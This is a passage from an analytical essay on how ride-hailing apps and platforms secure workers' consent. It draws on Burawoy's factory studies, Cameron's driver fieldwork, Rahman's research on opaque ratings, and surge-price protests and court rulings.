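His later fieldwork complicates the argument. In 1984 he worked in a Hungarian machine shop with similar machines and piece rates, but without a guaranteed minimum, and found that people there worked harder. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that a game can get people to work hard without much pressure, though not necessarily harder than they would under pressure. At a Hungarian steel mill, he and his colleagues had to spend a Saturday painting the mill for a visit by the prime minister. They did it even though they thought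 it was absurd and joked about "painting socialism".

In Varela's interview with him, also called *Manufacturing Consent* (2019), Burawoy says that this kind of consent depended on secure jobs and strong unions and more or less disappeared in the 1980s. When workers in insecure jobs cause little trouble, he considers it an open question whether they consent or merely comply.

### Driving and interviewing

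Ride-hailing drivers have no foreman and seldom meet a colleague. Cameron, a management professor at the Wharton School, wanted to know what kept them engaged. According to Knowledge at Wharton, she at first believed the common story that gig work is terrible and exploitative, but found that drivers' views were more mixed.

Her main article on consent, *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), reports a seven-year study of the industry. *"Making Out" While Driving*, which covers four years, describes how she did the fieldwork. It draws on 160 hours of observation as a driver in a large East Coast city between 2016 and 2019, and on 112 rides as a passenger. She interviewed 63 drivers in 23 North American cities, 44 of them again about two years later and 36 a third time. Most of the drivers relied on driving as their main income. She gives the total as 136 interviews, although these figures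 add up to 143. She also experimented while driving, chasing bonuses on some days and ignoring them on others.

In the 2024 article, Cameron argues that the software produces consent, which she defines as enthusiastic compliance, by dividing the work into many small choices. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, she says that a driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the software more than a hundred times. The choice each interaction gives the driver is small, she says, "but it is very real".

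### One shift, choice by choice

Suppose a woman drives on a Friday evening. The table shows her shift, using features that Cameron and others describe. The details vary by city and company and change often.

| Moment | What the driver decides | What the company or its software has already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | When and where to go online | Fares, and which areas the map marks as busy |
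| A request arrives | Whether to accept it | Which passenger she gets, and that refusals go on her record |
| On the road | Whether to follow the suggested route | That ignoring the directions may count as possible fraud |
| With the passenger | Whether to chat, offer water or keep quiet | That the passenger can rate her, and that low ratings can cost her the job |
| Between rides | Whether to wait, move or open a rival's app | How prices rise with demand, and that waiting is unpaid |
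| A bonus offer | Whether to try for it | The number of rides, the deadline and the amount |
| Going home | When to stop | A message saying that ten more minutes would match yesterday's earnings |

The driver makes the decisions in the middle column, and some of them matter a great deal. She can go home whenever she likes, for example, which few factory workers can do. But none of her decisions can change anything in the right-hand column.

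The bonus shows how a free choice can have an almost inevitable answer. Say the company offers $60 for completing 40 rides by Sunday night. She has done 36, and each ride pays her about $8. Four more rides would bring in

4 × 8 + 60 = $92,

or $23 each, while three would bring in only $24. She doesn't have to be deceived, or feel especially free, to keep going. Cameron and colleagues describe a researcher, Sarah Mason, who drove for Lyft and sometimes worked more than 50 hours a week to earn a bonus of this type, accepting rides that felt potentially dangerous.

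The rating works by threat rather than steering, because a driver whose rating falls too low risks losing access to the app. So when a driver is polite to a rude passenger, we can't tell from her behaviour whether the company has steered her or frightened her.

### Following the app and gaming it

Cameron found that drivers use two sets of tactics, which she calls engagement and deviance. In engagement tactics, drivers follow the app's prompts and hope to benefit. In deviance tactics, they manipulate the data the software collects about them, for example by switching the app on and off, or by declining several rides in a row to push up the price. Drivers using either set feel they are making skilful choices. They also stay online, which is one of the company's main aims, so Cameron counts both groups as consenting.

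*"Making Out" While Driving* describes a similar division. Some drivers play a "relational game", in which they try to give passengers a good ride. One kept three phone chargers, an umbrella and two blankets in the car. Another gave upset passengers what she called "7-minute interventions". These drivers track their success through the app's ratings and tend to think the system works on their behalf. Others play an "efficiency game", in which they try to earn as much as possible for their time. They do nothing extra for passengers and keep their own records. They see the company as an adversary, and some manipulate the app.

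The efficiency players are a problem for the claim that steering works only when people don't notice it. They know the company's interests differ from their own, but they still work hard.

It is less clear that gaming the app always serves the company. *Selling the self* quotes a driver who "shuffles" passengers at the airport. If a passenger is waiting in the wrong place, the driver says nothing for four minutes, then sends them to the right one and collects a cancellation fee before they get there. This leaves the company with an annoyed customer. The theory also risks fitting whatever drivers do if both obeying the app and cheating it count as consent. Theories of ideology have the same problem when they treat both denial and admission as proof. Cameron partly avoids this by tying consent to staying online, since drivers can and do quit, but a driver who hates the job and needs the money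 will also stay online.

The online appendix to *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* also objects that Cameron implicitly assumes all drivers can use the deviance tactics equally. A driver who has to cover the weekly rent on her car by Sunday may not be able to afford to decline five rides in a row.

There is also a question of whom Cameron met. Her drivers had been in the industry for an average of 14 months when she first interviewed them, while *Selling the self* cites evidence that the typical Uber driver stays for less than six. She found about half of them by hailing rides, which tends to turn up people who have stayed. Suppose that of every 100 people who start driving, 70 quit after three months and 30 stay for two years. If people join at a steady rate and all drive the same hours, the share of long-stayers on the road at any moment is

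(30 × 24) / (30 × 24 + 70 × 3) ≈ 77%,

although they make up only 30% of those who join. The fieldwork may describe these people very well and still overstate how many of those who try the job come to like it.

### Bringing one's own self to the job

*Selling the self* reviews other people's research to explain why workers keep coming back to platforms that often pay badly. It attributes this to "neo-normative control", in which an organisation directs people's work through their wish for independence and self-expression. This kind of control encourages workers to be themselves in ways that suit the firm, whereas older forms of company culture encouraged them to become loyal members of it. The concept is close to Han's friendly power, but includes more detail about how such control might work.

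Cameron and colleagues describe three mechanisms. Platforms get workers to treat themselves as the product, which can mean polishing a profile or always seeming available. They encourage people to bring their whole selves to work. For example, a driver decorates her car with unicorn stickers that get passengers talking, and a father delivers meals with his children in the van. Platforms also make the work feel like a game, with badges, status levels and bonuses called "Quests".

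In each case, both the worker and the company benefit. A driver who learns when prices rise at the airport gains a skill, but it may be useless in any other job. She can choose her hours, but the better-paid ones tend to be when other people would rather not work.

The review includes less evidence on how much difference these mechanisms make. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge a lack of systematic research comparing the time people give to platform work with the time they would give to other jobs. They also cite figures that suggest a simpler reason for returning, which is that workers need the money. Nearly one in seven American platform workers earned less than the federal minimum wage, and 30% relied on food assistance. Many people in that position would keep working whether or not they thought of themselves as entrepreneurs. Some workers quoted in the review clearly don't see themselves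 that way, including those who felt like "lab-rat freelancers" because a platform kept experimenting with their ratings and pay.

### When players can't learn the rules

Burawoy's operators knew the quota and what they would earn for beating it. Minotakis, in the 2026 paper on Burawoy and algorithmic management, points out that platform workers often don't. Couriers compete for the best spot near a popular restaurant and try to work out how many offers they can refuse, but the company can change the pay without warning. Minotakis concludes that consent to this kind of management is more precarious than it looks, especially during disputes, when workers can see that the software serves the employer. Alex Wood, in *Algorithmic Management*, also criticizes researchers who borrow Burawoy's idea of games, because Burawoy meant it to explain consent among people with stable, secure jobs, which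 gig workers rarely have.

The best evidence of how hidden rules affect people comes from skilled freelancers rather than drivers. For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman spent more than three years studying a platform where clients hire freelancers. Almost everyone had close to five stars, so the ratings hardly helped clients choose. The platform replaced the ratings with a score calculated by a secret method. Some freelancers' scores fell after projects that had apparently gone well, and they could neither find out why nor appeal. In a Marxist Sociology Blog post, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman quotes a top-rated freelancer who compared the score to a grade "based on criteria you didn't know about". His later book, *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024), draws on 118 interviews and reaches similar conclusions.

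The platform controlled these workers even though they felt controlled, but this did not always benefit the platform. Some workers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others did less on the platform. Those who depended on it and whose scores had fallen tried to persuade clients to deal with them privately. This could get their accounts suspended, and the platform earned nothing from private deals. Those who could manage without the platform looked for work elsewhere, although no rival offered as many clients.

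This is ambiguous evidence for the dependence claim. People who felt less free did less of what the platform wanted, but the secret score had also changed their prospects. If any new project might lower a freelancer's score for no reason she can discover, taking on fewer projects is a sensible precaution, however free she feels.

*From Autonomy to Alienation* (2026), based on interviews with 31 male drivers in India, reports that they said the job stripped them of dignity, despite the promise that they would be their own bosses. Cameron's drivers worked in North America, so the difference in their views may come from local pay and job options as much as from the app.

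### Drivers who organise

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, use the word "algoactivism" for resistance to management by algorithm. It ranges from individual workarounds to organising, public argument and lawsuits.

Ride-hailing has had all of these. In May 2019, two days before Uber went public, drivers in several American cities and in London logged off in protest, some for two hours and some for a day. The same month, the Washington TV station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together for a minute or two so that the software would detect a shortage and raise the price. This is one of Cameron's deviance tactics, but the drivers were using it together to resist the company's control over fares.

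In Britain, a group of Uber drivers went to court to establish that they were not independent businesses. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that they were workers, entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The court noted that Uber set the fares and could log drivers out for ten minutes if they refused too many rides. The judges based their ruling on what drivers could actually decide, so how free the drivers felt did not affect it.

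Most drivers have never joined a strike. A defender of Cameron could cite this as evidence of consent, but it is weak evidence, because people who never meet will find it hard to strike together even if they all want to. When Cameron asked one driver whether he ever saw other drivers, he said yes, as icons of cars in the passenger app. La Boétie's unhappy subjects faced the same problem of acting together. Wood cites research in which platform workers expressed a strong desire for labour rights and collective representation.

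### Drivers who have weighed it up

Some drivers stay because the job suits them. Cameron says that most people she talks to enjoy app-based work or at least consider it better than their alternatives. She calls driving a "good bad job" because its attractions hide serious structural problems. But a driver may see those problems clearly and still choose driving over another flawed job. For example, a driver might turn down a warehouse job with fixed shifts because driving lets her take her father to the hospital.

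In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), the economists Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and Oehlsen used Uber's records of when drivers worked to estimate the lowest pay each would accept for a given hour. If a driver would work an hour for $12 and earns $20, she gains $8. They estimated that drivers' total gain was more than twice what it would be under less flexible arrangements. Two of the four had worked for Uber, and the estimate relies on drivers' hours reflecting what their time is worth to them, although bonuses and prompts also influence those hours. Even so, a gain that large would be hard to dismiss as an illusion.

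It also makes the drivers' feeling of freedom harder to interpret. Drivers may feel free because they have more control over their hours than they would in most jobs they could get. If so, they would be right about that control, and the company would not be exploiting a false belief.

### Why fieldwork cannot settle the dependence claim

Over years of driving and interviewing, Cameron could learn things that a click log doesn't show. She could see that two drivers had different reasons for accepting the same ride, and by going back to people she could hear how their views had changed. Burawoy, a Marxist, was surprised to find people working so hard in Chicago, and Cameron had expected to find misery. Their surprise makes it less likely that either simply saw what their theories predicted.

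There is therefore strong evidence that many drivers feel they make real choices while a company influences where, when and for how long they drive. Cameron also gives a believable explanation, that the feeling arises from dozens of small decisions that each have a visible result.

But the dependence claim is about how drivers would respond to the same prompts if they felt less free, which no one can observe by riding along. Drivers who feel trapped also differ from those who feel free in other ways, such as how much they owe and whether they could find other work. Cameron's experiments on herself don't help much either, because she knew which condition she was testing each day and had a university salary.

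Drivers might even work longer when they feel less free. A driver who needs $640 a week and clears $16 an hour after petrol has to drive for 40 hours. If the company cuts her earnings to $14 an hour, she will probably feel less free, and she will have to drive for almost 46 hours. An observer riding with her would see her become more resentful and work longer, but couldn't tell whether the resentment affected her hours.
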